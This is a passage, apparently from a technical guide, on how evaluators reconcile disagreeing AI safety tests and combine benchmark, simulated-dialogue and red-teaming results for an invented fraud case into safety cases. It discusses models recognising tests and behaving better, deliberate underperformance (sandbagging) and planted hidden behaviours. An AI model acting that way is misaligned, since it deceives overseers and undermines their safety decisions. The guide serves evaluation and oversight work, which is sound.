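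Human experts also disagree, and how much they disagree depends on the model. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts judging mental health advice disagreed most about boundaries in GPT-5's answers and about the severity of harm in Claude 4 Sonnet's. At least two people should therefore read each sampled transcript, and the evaluator can't assume that they will agree as much as they did on an earlier model.

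#### 4. What happens to the same requests in the other format?

The evaluator turns the requests from the harmful dialogues into single prompts and gives the benchmark's requests to the simulated user as goals. Each version needs several runs because the model's answers vary.

If the dialogue requests also produce harm as single prompts, the benchmark was missing an important kind of request. If they don't, but the benchmark's requests produce harm in conversation, the conversation itself weakens the model's refusals. If only the dialogue requests produce harm, and only in conversation, the harm depends on both the kind of request and the conversation.

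Some harmful dialogues can't be fairly condensed into one message. A user may collect five harmless-looking pieces over several turns, and putting them together in one message makes the purpose obvious. If the model refuses that message, it shows that the model recognises the plain request, but it is little evidence about the effect of conversation length.

#### 5. Does the gap survive equal attempts, turns and tools?

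The log may show how well each attacker did after the same number of tries. If not, the evaluator has to rerun the weaker attacker with the stronger one's allowance. Besides tries and turns, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists differences in access, such as whether the attacker can see the conversation history, tool feedback or the model's weights. If the gap in results closes, the allowance caused it; otherwise, the attackers probably differ in skill or method.

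Changing everything at once would show that the allowance mattered, but not which part of it did. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022) faced a similar problem in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*. Parents and adolescents differ both in where they observe behaviour and in whether they are describing themselves. They therefore added a stranger who watched recordings of the adolescent meeting unfamiliar peers. Like the parent, the stranger describes someone else, but sees them outside the home. Similarly, if the people in an evaluation hold conversations while the program sends single messages, the evaluator could add people limited to single messages, or a program that holds conversations.

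#### 6. Can the method that found nothing find a known fault?

When one test finds a fault and another does not, the evaluator runs the second test on a positive control, a model with a planted fault of that kind, using exactly the original settings. If the second test usually finds the planted fault, its clean result is evidence that the original model lacks the fault, and the first test may have raised a false alarm. If it usually misses the planted fault, its clean result hardly conflicts with the first test's finding.

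The evaluator should check the logs for technical failures before attributing a disagreement to the attacker. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 automated attacks against one deliberately vulnerable system. The study's software didn't retry when Claude's service was overloaded, which made Claude look less capable than it was. The study also shows that even 30 runs per group can reliably detect only a large difference, such as 50% against 86%.

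How well a method works can depend on the fault it is looking for. *AuditBench* gave an investigating program 16 attempts at each of its models with planted behaviours. With ordinary chat alone, the program identified a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 runs and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, it identified the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animal welfare in 37. Results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less with models trained on examples of it. The control should therefore have the same kind of fault that the other test found, and the evaluator should run that test on it too. If both methods miss the fault, it may be too hard to find in that control.

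The test that found something needs the opposite check, which is to run it on a model that is odd but acceptable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harmless model built to overuse double negatives, as one of the deliberately underperforming models did. If a test flags both models, it is responding to the double negatives rather than the underperformance.

#### 7. Did the model recognise one of the tests?

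The evaluator compares how often the model mentions being tested in each set of transcripts, then changes the clues that reveal the test and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. Recognising the test may explain the gap if it is more common in the clean test and makes the model more careful. If it is equally common in both, it is a less likely cause, but both results may be too favourable.

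Checking whether the model recognised the test comes last because it is the hardest check to finish. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of signs is little evidence that it didn't. Recognition also falls between two cases of the Operations Triad Model, because the AI model does behave differently in different settings, but one of those settings is the test itself. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, this limits what all the tests together can reveal.

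### The checks applied to the invented case

The benchmark (0%) and the human campaigns (40%) have the widest gap in the company's table, but they test different claims, so they don't contradict each other. That leaves one comparison under each claim.

For ordinary use, the benchmark had 0 harmful results in 520 prompts and the simulation had 4 in 300 dialogues. The 95% intervals, 0% to 0.7% and 0.4% to 3.4%, overlap slightly. Length alone could explain the gap, because a dialogue contains more answers and so has more chances to fail. If a prompt and a dialogue were equally likely to fail, all four failures would be in the dialogues only 1.8% of the time. But if each dialogue has ten answers and each harmful dialogue has one harmful answer, the comparison is between 0 in 520 answers and 4 in 3,000. If each answer is equally likely to be harmful, the chance that all four are in the dialogues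 rises to about 53%.

The company next has two people read all the benchmark answers and dialogues without seeing the original verdicts. They overturn one of the four failures, in which the assistant answered an ambiguous request about fake invoices by explaining how to recognise them. The company's definition allows this. Three harmful dialogues remain, which is exactly 1 in 100, with an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

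This correction lowers the likelihood ratio for the dialogues from 2.9 to 0.70, so they now count slightly in the model's favour, but neither side should rely heavily on a result that one verdict can reverse. The correction also doesn't explain the gap between the benchmark and the dialogues.

For determined misuse, the intervals are 5% to 85% for the human campaigns and 0% to 31% for the automated ones. Chance or a weak attacking program could explain the gap. The company has no record of the program's turns and tries, so it skips the comparison at equal effort. Instead, it tests the program on a positive control, a copy of the assistant trained to help with fraud. The program finds this fault in 1 of 10 runs.

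At a detection rate of 10%, ten automated campaigns would all fail to break a faulty assistant 35% of the time. The company had assumed that the program would break 20% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the rate for unacceptable models is also 10%, the ten failed campaigns have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence of safety or danger. Even if the program never breaks an acceptable model, the ratio is 0.35, which is only weak evidence of safety.

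| Result | Likelihood ratio before the checks | After | Belief in unacceptable risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark, 0 of 520 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20%, unchanged |
| Simulated conversations, 4 of 300, corrected to 3 | 2.9 | 0.70 | 74%, now 41% |
| Human red teaming, 2 of 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 76%, unchanged |
| Automated red teaming, 0 of 10 | 0.31 | 1 | 24%, now 50% |

The most likely explanation for the second disagreement is therefore that the program, as the company ran it, was too weak to find the fault. Ten control runs are too few to confirm this, because the interval for the detection rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate were 45%, ten failed runs would be strong evidence of safety. Thirty control runs with three successes would narrow the interval to between 2% and 27%. A few human campaigns against the control would show whether its fault is unusually hard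 to find.

The model may have recognized that it was being tested. That could have made its results on the benchmark, in the dialogues and in the failed automated campaigns look too good, but it can't explain why two attacks by human red teamers succeeded.

### When to stop

The evaluator can stop investigating a disagreement when every remaining explanation would lead to the same decision. To check this, the evaluator can list the explanations and write down what the company would do if each were true.

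For determined misuse, the company doesn't need to know whether the program lacked turns, tries or skill. In each case, the automated campaigns are weak evidence of what a skilled person can achieve, and the two human successes still count. If the true success rate were exactly the tolerated 1 in 10, two or more successes in five campaigns would occur about 8% of the time. Additional human campaigns would help the company more than further work on the program.

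The company can also skip the format check for its claim about ordinary use. That claim is about conversations, so the company needs more dialogues with realistic users whatever caused the gap with the benchmark. Engineers trying to fix the assistant would still have good reason to look for the cause, because an assistant that gives way over several turns needs different training from one that fails on a particular type of request.

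The evaluator should also stop if the budget only allows a check too small to distinguish the remaining explanations, and should report those explanations as unresolved.

### Why to choose the checks in advance

With seven checks, someone who already knows the results can nearly always find an explanation that suits them. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of pointing to a cause that isn't there, at least one will do so 30% of the time.

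People may also examine only the results they dislike. In the invented case, supporters of release had a reason to question the four harmful dialogues, and opponents had a reason to question the failed automated attacks. Both checks were sound, but checking only the dialogues would have shifted the evidence towards release, and checking only the attacks would have shifted it towards delay.

De Los Reyes and colleagues require researchers to predict before collecting data whether reports will agree and, if not, why. Researchers must also set the threshold for agreement, such as at least 80% of the outcome measures favouring the treatment in a treatment trial. If the reports unexpectedly disagree, researchers may look for measurement faults, but they must not decide afterwards that the disagreement reveals a real difference between settings.

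An AI company can register its checks in the same way, by giving a dated plan to someone outside the testing team before the first result. The plan should state how large a disagreement must be to trigger the checks, their order, the number of control runs, who will read the transcripts, and what each outcome will mean. It should apply the same checks to favourable and unfavourable results. For instance, the invented company could have written that if the program found the planted fault in fewer than half of the control runs, its failed campaigns would not count in favour of release.

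Registration prevents people from choosing the checks, thresholds and interpretations to suit the results. It doesn't make a small test more precise, and evaluators can't anticipate every cause when they register. They can still investigate an explanation they think of afterwards, provided they label it as exploratory and test it on new runs. If a reader notices that all three harmful dialogues began with a question about invoices, the company should write down that hypothesis and generate new dialogues about invoices and other subjects, because the hypothesis came from the original three and they can't also confirm it.

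## Ways to combine the results into one judgment

The invented company has four results, each with a likelihood ratio. The benchmark was clean (0.25), three of 300 simulated conversations contained a harmful answer (0.70), two of five human campaigns succeeded (3.2), and the ten failed automated campaigns are neutral evidence (1). To reach one decision about release, the company could average the results, let any serious failure block the release, multiply the ratios, or reach a verdict on each claim and combine the verdicts by a rule.

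### Averaging into a score

The four harm rates, 0%, 1%, 40% and 0%, average 10.25%. The company has no limit to compare this average with, because it mixes prompts, conversations and two-day campaigns. The company can instead divide each rate by the maximum rate allowed under the corresponding claim. The rates are then 0, 1, 4 and 0 times their limits. These average 1.25, which is above 1, so the model fails.

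The harder problem with averaging is that good results make up for bad ones. If the company added two more sets of fixed prompts and the model passed both, the average would fall to 0.83 and the model would pass, although it would be just as easy to misuse. The average depends just as much on the weights. If the other tests share the remaining weight equally, the average is 2.2 when human red teaming gets half the weight and 0.7 when it gets a tenth.

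#### Measurement trees

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more transparent kind of score, the measurement tree. Its leaves are the data. Each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it with a function the designer chooses, and the top node holds the overall score. In one example, one node summarises the values 1 and 3, another summarises 2 and 2, and the top node summarises those two nodes. If every node takes the mean, all three score 2. If every node takes the maximum, the lower nodes score 3 and 2, and the top node scores 3. Readers can trace the overall score down the tree to the data.

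Greenberg and colleagues also define a ranking for trees with the same structure, in which one tree ranks at or below another only when it scores no higher at every node. If one model does better in red teaming and another does better on fixed prompts, their trees can't be ranked, even though their top scores can be compared.

#### The NIST pilot

NIST tried the method in a pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. The tasks were harmless stand-ins. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

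The pilot had three levels of testing. Model testing used a fixed set of prompts, red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them as they might in everyday life. Annotators labelled the dialogues, and the 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers filled in questionnaires. The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher scores mean more risk. NIST (2025) published the scores of three applications in full:

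| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall index (the maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three levels, for comparison | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

The index uses means or medians at its lower nodes, but the top node takes the highest score among the three testing levels. Each level had the highest score for one application, so leaving out any level would have made one application look less risky. NIST warns against comparing the columns because the applications and tasks differ. Greenberg and colleagues don't rank the models either, because the method does not yet account for uncertainty.

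The meal planner shows why uncertainty matters. Its index of 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, which used small samples. The fixed set for this task had only eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the much lower field-testing score. Users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. Taking the maximum makes 6.30 the overall score whichever explanation is right.

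Choices lower in the tree can also change the index. Field testers' answers to five questions about the TV guide scored 5, 1.67, 5, 5 and 0. The designers took the median, 5. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the overall index from 4.29 to 3.55.

Averaging at the lower levels can hide a serious fault. In the red teaming of the TV guide, rule-breaking was one of nine annotated items, including unnatural dialogue and superfluous information, which together made up half of the red-teaming score. The guide scored 5.40 for rule-breaking. If it had scored the maximum of 10, its red-teaming score would have risen only from 3.55 to 3.80, and the overall index would have stayed at 4.29. The pilot set out to measure validity and reliability, so this structure may have suited its purpose. But a company that used the same structure to measure whether its system helps with fraud could easily miss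 that it does.

The evaluation's designers choose the structure and the functions, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may affect the outcome. In the pilot, the designers matched the questions to the property they wanted to measure only after testing. In future, NIST plans to do this matching while designing the questions, and to explore giving items different weights. A plain mean is also a choice of weights, because it counts every item equally.

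NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published in September 2026, outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, describes a four-stage method for building a customised assessment from several tests and tools.

### A veto for any serious failure

Under a veto, one sufficiently bad result blocks release, however good the others are. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes such a rule for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The team sets each measure to observe, review or block. Critical findings on a fixed list, such as leaked personal data, block a release even if someone has set the measure to observe by mistake. Missing evidence never leads to approval, so a developer cannot avoid a veto by not running the test. Anything that does not pass goes to a person for review.

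*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, separates mandatory gates from measures that only help developers find faults. Developers should make a system as useful as they can within the gates. The survey's example of a gate for safety-critical uses is a catastrophic-event rate below 0.1% in high-risk scenarios. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes about 3,000 independent trials without a catastrophic event. A developer with 200 scenarios can block a system that fails one of them, but can't show that a system with no failures is within the limit.

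The main cost of a veto is false alarms. If four independent tests each raise a false alarm on 5% of acceptable models, at least one of them does so for

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

of acceptable models. With ten tests the share is 40%. To keep the total at 5% with four tests, each may wrongly flag only 1.3% of acceptable models, and making a test that reluctant to raise an alarm usually makes it miss more unacceptable ones.

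Combining two scorers involves the same trade-off. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of red teaming for personal AI agents, used two models to judge the same scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.8, one judge found harm in 16.4% of them and the other in 19.6%. The rate was 28.4% when a scenario counted as harmful if either judge found harm, and 7.6% when both had to agree. The four models tested ranked in the same order under both rules, so the choice of rule matters most to an evaluator who compares a rate with a fixed limit.

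For the invented assistant, blocking release after any harmful answer would contradict the company's own claims. In 300 dialogues, a model at the tolerated rate of 1 harmful conversation in 100 has a 95% chance of producing at least one. The veto needs a threshold that fits the claim, such as blocking release if two or more of five human campaigns succeed. This rule would block the assistant, along with 91% of models that people break in 60% of campaigns and 8% of models at the tolerated rate of 1 successful campaign in 10.

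The company could let a single confirmed case block the release for a few severe harms, such as the model giving a complete working method for taking over bank accounts. It would have to define these harms before testing.

### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

Multiplying the likelihood ratios uses all the evidence, including the favourable results that a veto leaves out. The company's four original ratios were 0.25, 2.9, 3.2 and 0.31. Their product is about 0.70, which lowers the belief that the risk is unacceptable from 50% to 41%. If the company ignores the grouping of the fixed prompts, the first ratio becomes 0.073 and the product 0.20, which lowers the belief to 17%. With the ratios corrected after the checks, the product is 0.56 and the belief is 36%.

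The product of 0.70 doesn't show that the tests disagree. Two results each count three- or fourfold in the model's favour, and two count about threefold against it. Four tests that gave almost no evidence either way, with a ratio of 0.91 each, would give about the same product. In that case the company would need more informative tests, whereas here it needs to find out why its tests disagree.

Multiplying the ratios also requires that they all compare the same two hypotheses. The company's four ratios belong to two separate claims, and a model can satisfy one but not the other, so multiplying all four is a mistake.

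This mistake can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the company initially thinks each claim has a 29% chance of being false and treats the two claims as independent, so the chance that at least one is false is 50%. Updating each claim with only the corrected results of its own tests raises that chance to 60%. Multiplying all four corrected ratios together instead lowers it to 36%, because the clean benchmark then offsets the successful human campaigns.

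### Separate verdicts combined by a stated rule

The company can avoid this by multiplying ratios only within each claim and applying a rule that it wrote down before testing. Because it considers a bad release ten times as bad as a delay, it needs the odds that a claim is false to be 0.1 or less, a probability of about 9%. Its rule might be:

- If both claims meet the limit, release the assistant to the public.
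- If only the ordinary-use claim meets it, release the assistant to a small group of identified customers.
- Otherwise, don't release it.

The corrected results then give two verdicts:

| Claim | Ratios | Product | Belief that the claim is false, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.25 and 0.70 | 0.18 | 15% |
| Determined misuse | 3.2 and 1 | 3.2 | 76% |

Neither claim meets the limit, but the company has to respond differently to each. The evidence on ordinary use is favourable, but there is too little of it. Another 38 clean dialogues would bring the ratio down to 0.1, although the company would still have to correct for its unrealistic mix of simulated users. The evidence on determined misuse is unfavourable, so the engineers need to fix the assistant and have new people attack it.

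A manager who initially thought each claim had a 20% chance of being false would reach a different decision. The odds against the ordinary-use claim would fall from 0.25 to 0.04, well within the limit, while the odds against the misuse claim would rise to 0.8. Under the rule, the manager would release the assistant to identified customers.

Separate verdicts also have drawbacks. Someone has to decide which tests count towards which claim, and some tests are relevant to both. For instance, a benchmark failure on a plainly worded request would also suggest that the model is vulnerable to determined misuse. Each additional claim also adds another chance of rejecting an acceptable model. With two independent claims and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each, the company would wrongly block 9.75% of models that satisfy both.

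### When the tests fail together

Even within one claim, multiplying ratios assumes that the tests make independent mistakes. Suppose four tests each miss 30% of unsafe models. If their misses are independent, all four miss the same model 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose a common cause, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, blinds all four tests to one unsafe model in ten. If each test still misses 30% of the other unsafe models, together they miss

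0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁴ = 10.7%.

| Number of tests | Unsafe models missed by every test, if misses are independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 10.0% |

When a common cause makes all the tests miss the same unsafe models, going from four tests to eight hardly helps. You can't see this problem from the tests' individual miss rates either. If each test misses 30% of all unsafe models, including those it misses because of the common cause, the four tests together still miss 10.2%.

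The common cause weakens the evidence just as much. If each test independently clears 95% of acceptable models, four clean results lower the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of about 100 when the tests' misses are independent, but by a factor of only 7.6 when the misses share the common cause.

Kaur warns of this limit for models that recognise tests. Kaur also calculates what a single source of evidence can contribute, but does not resolve how to combine sources.

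The company can make a rough allowance for a common cause by choosing one more number. Let *c* be the probability that an unacceptable model behaves in all the tests exactly as an acceptable one would. In that case the results are no evidence either way, so their ratio is 1. The combined ratio is therefore

*c* + (1 − *c*) × product.

For ordinary use, a *c* of 10% raises the ratio from 0.18 to 0.26 and keeps it above 0.1 however many clean dialogues the company adds. Starting from even odds, the company could therefore never meet its limit by adding more tests of the same kind. It would first have to make the common cause less likely, for example by replaying real conversations, which models seem to take for tests less often. No one has measured *c*, so its value would be a guess, but leaving it out of the product amounts to guessing that it is zero.

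### What a second line of evidence adds

Engineers of safety-critical software had to combine separate lines of evidence into one judgment long before AI evaluators did. The safety case for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two such lines, known as legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg adds.

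They call two legs independent if the doubts multiply, so two legs with 90% confidence each, and therefore 10% doubt, leave 1% doubt together, or 99% confidence. They consider independence unlikely in practice, because if engineers discover that one leg rests on a false assumption, they may not understand the system well, which makes the other leg more doubtful too.

In one of their examples, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption and leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumptions are true. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. If *r* is the probability that both legs rest on false assumptions, the doubt left by two legs is at most

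0.1 × (1 − *r*) + *r*.

Confidence rises to 89.1% if *r* is 1%, as it would be if the assumptions failed independently, and to 85.5% if *r* is 5%. If the assumptions always fail together, *r* is 10% and the second leg doesn't raise confidence. The formula is cautious because it adds no extra confidence when both legs are sound, so confidence can't exceed 90%.

#### When good news lowers confidence

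*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses a more detailed case, in which an expert has to judge whether a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The first leg of the argument is a long series of tests without a failure. An oracle decides whether each response is correct, much as a scorer marks a model's answers. The second leg is a formal verification that the program matches its specification.

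Either leg of the argument, testing or verification, can mislead. Littlewood and Wright assume that a faulty oracle reports no failures and that every program passes verification against a wrong specification. They also allow a wrong specification to make a faulty oracle more likely.

A second line of evidence often reduces doubt. With one set of starting beliefs, each line alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and both together leave 4.5%, which is still well above the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the two doubts.

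Whether the faults occur together can matter even more than the second leg. In another example, the expert puts the chance of a wrong specification at 20%, and the system then passes 4,602 tests and the verification. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is sound whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is faulty in those cases.

Favourable evidence can lower confidence. In an extreme example, the expert is 99.6% confident before testing and only 66.8% confident after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert's starting beliefs imply that even a system built to a correct specification would typically fail about seven times in that many tests, so a run with no failures had less than a 1% chance unless the oracle was faulty. The run therefore raises the expert's probability that both the oracle and the specification are wrong from 0.4% to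 33%.

Adding a second favourable leg can have the same effect:

| Evidence | Confidence, first example | Confidence, second example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| Verification alone | 96.6% | 67.018% |
| Clean tests alone | 99.96% | 70.8% |
| Both | 96.7% | 67.025% |

In the first example, adding the verification to the clean tests lowers confidence by more than three percentage points. The expert thought a program had only about a 1% chance of passing against a correct specification, whereas every program passes against a wrong one. Passing therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. In the second example, adding 19,921 clean tests to the verification raises confidence by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

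Littlewood and Wright found such cases through a numerical search, and they concede that some of the beliefs behind them look unrealistic. They don't say how often real experts would meet the problem. Whether it arises in their model also depends on the claim being tested, since clean tests never lower confidence that a system is completely free of failures. Even so, their analysis is a good reason for evaluators to check the scorer when a result is better than expected.

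The same thing could happen with the invented benchmark. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the scorer can't recognise fraud and passes every answer. If the prompts are independent and the company starts from even odds, 520 clean answers raise the probability that the scorer is broken from 5% to 57%. The likelihood ratio for the clean run is then 0.46 instead of 0.073.

The simulated conversations can restore much of the lost value. If the same scorer marked them and correctly flagged three as harmful, it can recognise at least some fraud. Those three failures then make the good benchmark result more credible, an effect that a simple product leaves out. The two people who reread the benchmark answers and found no missed harm provide the same reassurance more directly.

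### Choosing a rule

All four rules block the invented assistant for a company that starts from even odds, but they differ in what would reverse the decision.

| Rule | Result | What would permit a public release |
|---|---|---|
| Average, relative to the limits | 1.25, where 1 is the limit | Two more clean benchmarks |
| Veto after two successful human campaigns in five | Blocked | A repaired assistant and new campaigns with at most one success in five |
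| Product of all four ratios | 0.56, where 0.1 is the limit | 114 more clean dialogues |
| Separate verdicts | Neither claim meets its limit | 38 more clean dialogues, and a repaired assistant that passes new human campaigns |

If the company averaged or multiplied the results, it could release the assistant without doing anything about the successful attacks. This is a strong reason not to use either method for this decision.

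An average is more useful to a developer who tests every new version of a model and wants to notice changes. The developer has to keep the tests and weights fixed, and should publish the whole tree so that readers can see which part changed. Even then, the average can stay the same when one test result improves and another gets worse.

A veto suits harms so severe that one confirmed case should stop a release. It is also a sensible way to decide which results need further checks. Every extra test adds another chance of an alarm, so a veto gives developers a reason to test less. A regulator that relies on a veto should therefore specify which tests to run and how much effort to put into them.

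Multiplying likelihood ratios is a suitable way to combine several tests of the same claim if evaluators have measured each test's error rates on models known to be safe or unsafe, and if the tests are as independent as possible. Few evaluators have these measurements. Without them, evaluators have to guess the ratios, and the product can look much more precise than those guesses.

Separate verdicts are the best choice for deciding whether to release a product that will have both ordinary users and determined attackers. They take more work, and they don't produce a single number for comparing models. A developer can also make favorable verdicts easier to get by writing weak claims or leaving out one that would be hard to support, so a reviewer has to examine the list of claims as critically as the test results.

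## Writing the judgment as a safety case

To check the company's verdicts, a reviewer needs to see how the company reached them from its test results. Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers in aerospace, car-making and healthcare now write them too.

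### The parts of a safety case

A case begins with a top claim, such as "the assistant is safe enough to offer to the public". No single test can support a claim that broad, so the author divides it into narrower subclaims and gives an argument, which explains why the top claim follows if the subclaims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), also give each step of the argument an optional sideclaim, which states the conditions the step depends on, such as that the subclaims cover every important hazard. They state these conditions separately because much of the remaining doubt is often about whether they hold.

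In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing such cases, the author first states what a test measured, then what the measurement means for safety, and justifies the move from one to the other. The invented company's scorer found no harmful answers to 520 fixed prompts. From this measurement, the company wants to conclude that the assistant rarely helps people who ask plainly for help with fraud. If the scorer were broken, the measurement would still be true but the conclusion could be false.

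A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 first check the logic, then search for defeaters, and then judge how confident they are. The case's author must either answer each defeater or show that the risk it poses is negligible and accept it as a remaining doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They recommend including people from outside the company in the search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

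### A small case for the invented assistant

The company's case has one branch for ordinary use and one for determined misuse. Confidence in the table is the probability that a claim is true, assuming the company started from even odds. The company tolerates about a 9% chance that a claim is false, so it needs 91% confidence.

| Part | Statement | State after the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is safe enough, with regard to fraud, to offer to adults on the company's website | Unsupported |
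| Sideclaim | The two branches cover every important way in which the assistant could help with fraud | Open |
| **Ordinary use** | No more than 1 in 100 fraud-related conversations contains a harmful answer | 85% confidence |
| Evidence | 0 harmful answers to 520 fixed prompts, and 3 harmful dialogues in 300 | Favourable |
| Defeater | The scorer may fail to recognise fraud | Answered: two people reread everything and found no missed harm |
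| Defeater | The simulated users don't match the real mix of users | Open: the company needs more dialogues with ordinary users |
| Defeater | The assistant may have recognised the tests and behaved better | Open |
| **Determined misuse** | A skilled person working alone for up to two days succeeds in no more than 1 campaign in 10 | 24% confidence |
| Evidence | 10 automated campaigns failed | No weight: the program found a planted fault in only 1 of 10 runs |
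| Defeater | 2 of 5 people got a harmful answer | Stands |

The sideclaim is open because attacks can spread. Someone who spends two days finding a way to get help with fraud can post it online, where other people can copy it in a minute. The claim about ordinary use formally covers those people's conversations, but the company's simulated users never had an attack to copy. The company could add a third branch on how quickly it would notice and block a published attack.

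The two successes by human red teamers are evidence against the claim about determined misuse, whereas the model recognizing tests would only weaken the link between the results and the claims. The successes could be bad luck, but the company can't dismiss them for that reason while treating its clean results as typical. It also can't treat the doubt they raise as negligible, because the observed success rate is far above the limit.

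### Three honest endings

The company can repair the assistant, perhaps by training the model on the two successful attacks or adding a filter, and then test it again. It should repeat those attacks and, more importantly, have new people look for new ones. OpenAI's newer model resisted all the old human attacks but still failed against some of GPT-Red's.

The number of campaigns needed depends on how often they would succeed against an inadequately repaired model. Using the earlier rates of 60% for an unacceptable model and 10% for an acceptable one, and starting again from even odds, three failed campaigns give 91% confidence. But a partial repair might reduce the success rate to 25%, which is still too high, and all three campaigns would fail against such a model 42% of the time. Telling 25% from 10% with the same confidence takes 13 failed campaigns. The repaired assistant is also a new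 version, so the company has to repeat the benchmark and the simulated conversations.

The second option is to narrow the claim. The company could offer the assistant only to a small group of customers whose identities it has checked, and drop the claim about anonymous attackers. It would then need evidence that the identity checks keep fraudsters out, or that it can spot an attack and close the account in time. The ordinary-use branch would still have to reach 91%.

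Narrowing a claim is honest only if the company also acts to make the narrower claim true. Changing "two days" to "two hours" would exclude the human successes from the claim, but real attackers would still have as much time as they liked. Closing an account after several suspicious requests might limit an attacker's effort, at least until they open another account. Redefining fraud to exclude the two harmful answers would be worse, unless the company could show that the original definition was mistaken and that it would have changed the definition even if the answers had been favourable.

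The third ending is no release. This is the right one if repairs keep failing, or if nobody can reduce a doubt that affects every test. The company should keep the unfinished case, because it records what went wrong and what evidence would change the decision. Under the company's written rule, a company that started from even odds doesn't release the assistant for now, and its summary for managers could read:

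> The assistant is not ready for release. Two of the five people who attacked it got help with fraud within two days, and our limit is one successful campaign in ten. The results for ordinary use are better, but they don't give us the confidence we require, and too few of our simulated users only wanted to avoid being cheated. We give no weight to the ten failed automated attacks, because the program that ran them usually missed a fault we had planted. We don't know whether the assistant recognised our tests. We will decide again after engineers repair it and new people attack it.

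### How confident each step has to be

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a real safety case template for arguing that an AI system is not capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

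The fragment they analysed has seven components, and all seven must be true for the claim to hold. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways. The product rule multiplies the seven figures, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts (one minus the confidence in each component) and subtracts the total from one. This gives the lowest confidence possible, however the components are related.

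| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Even a modest 95% confidence in the top-level claim therefore requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about the future, and harder for a whole safety case than for a fragment of one. They caution that the result depends on the structure of the argument, and that supporting one claim with several different lines of argument might give higher confidence.

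More testing alone could not give the invented company 99.3% confidence that its model is acceptable. Starting from even odds, that confidence requires a likelihood ratio of 0.007. On the assumed rates, seven failed human campaigns would be enough if no common cause, such as test recognition, could make an unacceptable model look acceptable in every test. If there is a 10% chance of such a cause, confidence can't rise above 91%. To reach 99.3%, the company would have to show that this chance is below 0.7%.

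The component figures are usually expert judgments. In the Delphi method, experts estimate a probability separately, read each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues propose a version in which language models play all the experts. They argue that others could then reproduce the estimates and inspect the reasoning more easily. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and similar models may share blind spots.

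They also suggest that the developer decide which defeaters to tackle first by considering how much each could reduce confidence, whether it threatens the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. For the assistant, the human successes come first because they are confirmed and affect a whole branch. Adding more ordinary users to the simulation comes next because it takes little work. Test recognition could matter more than the mix of users, but it is much harder to resolve.

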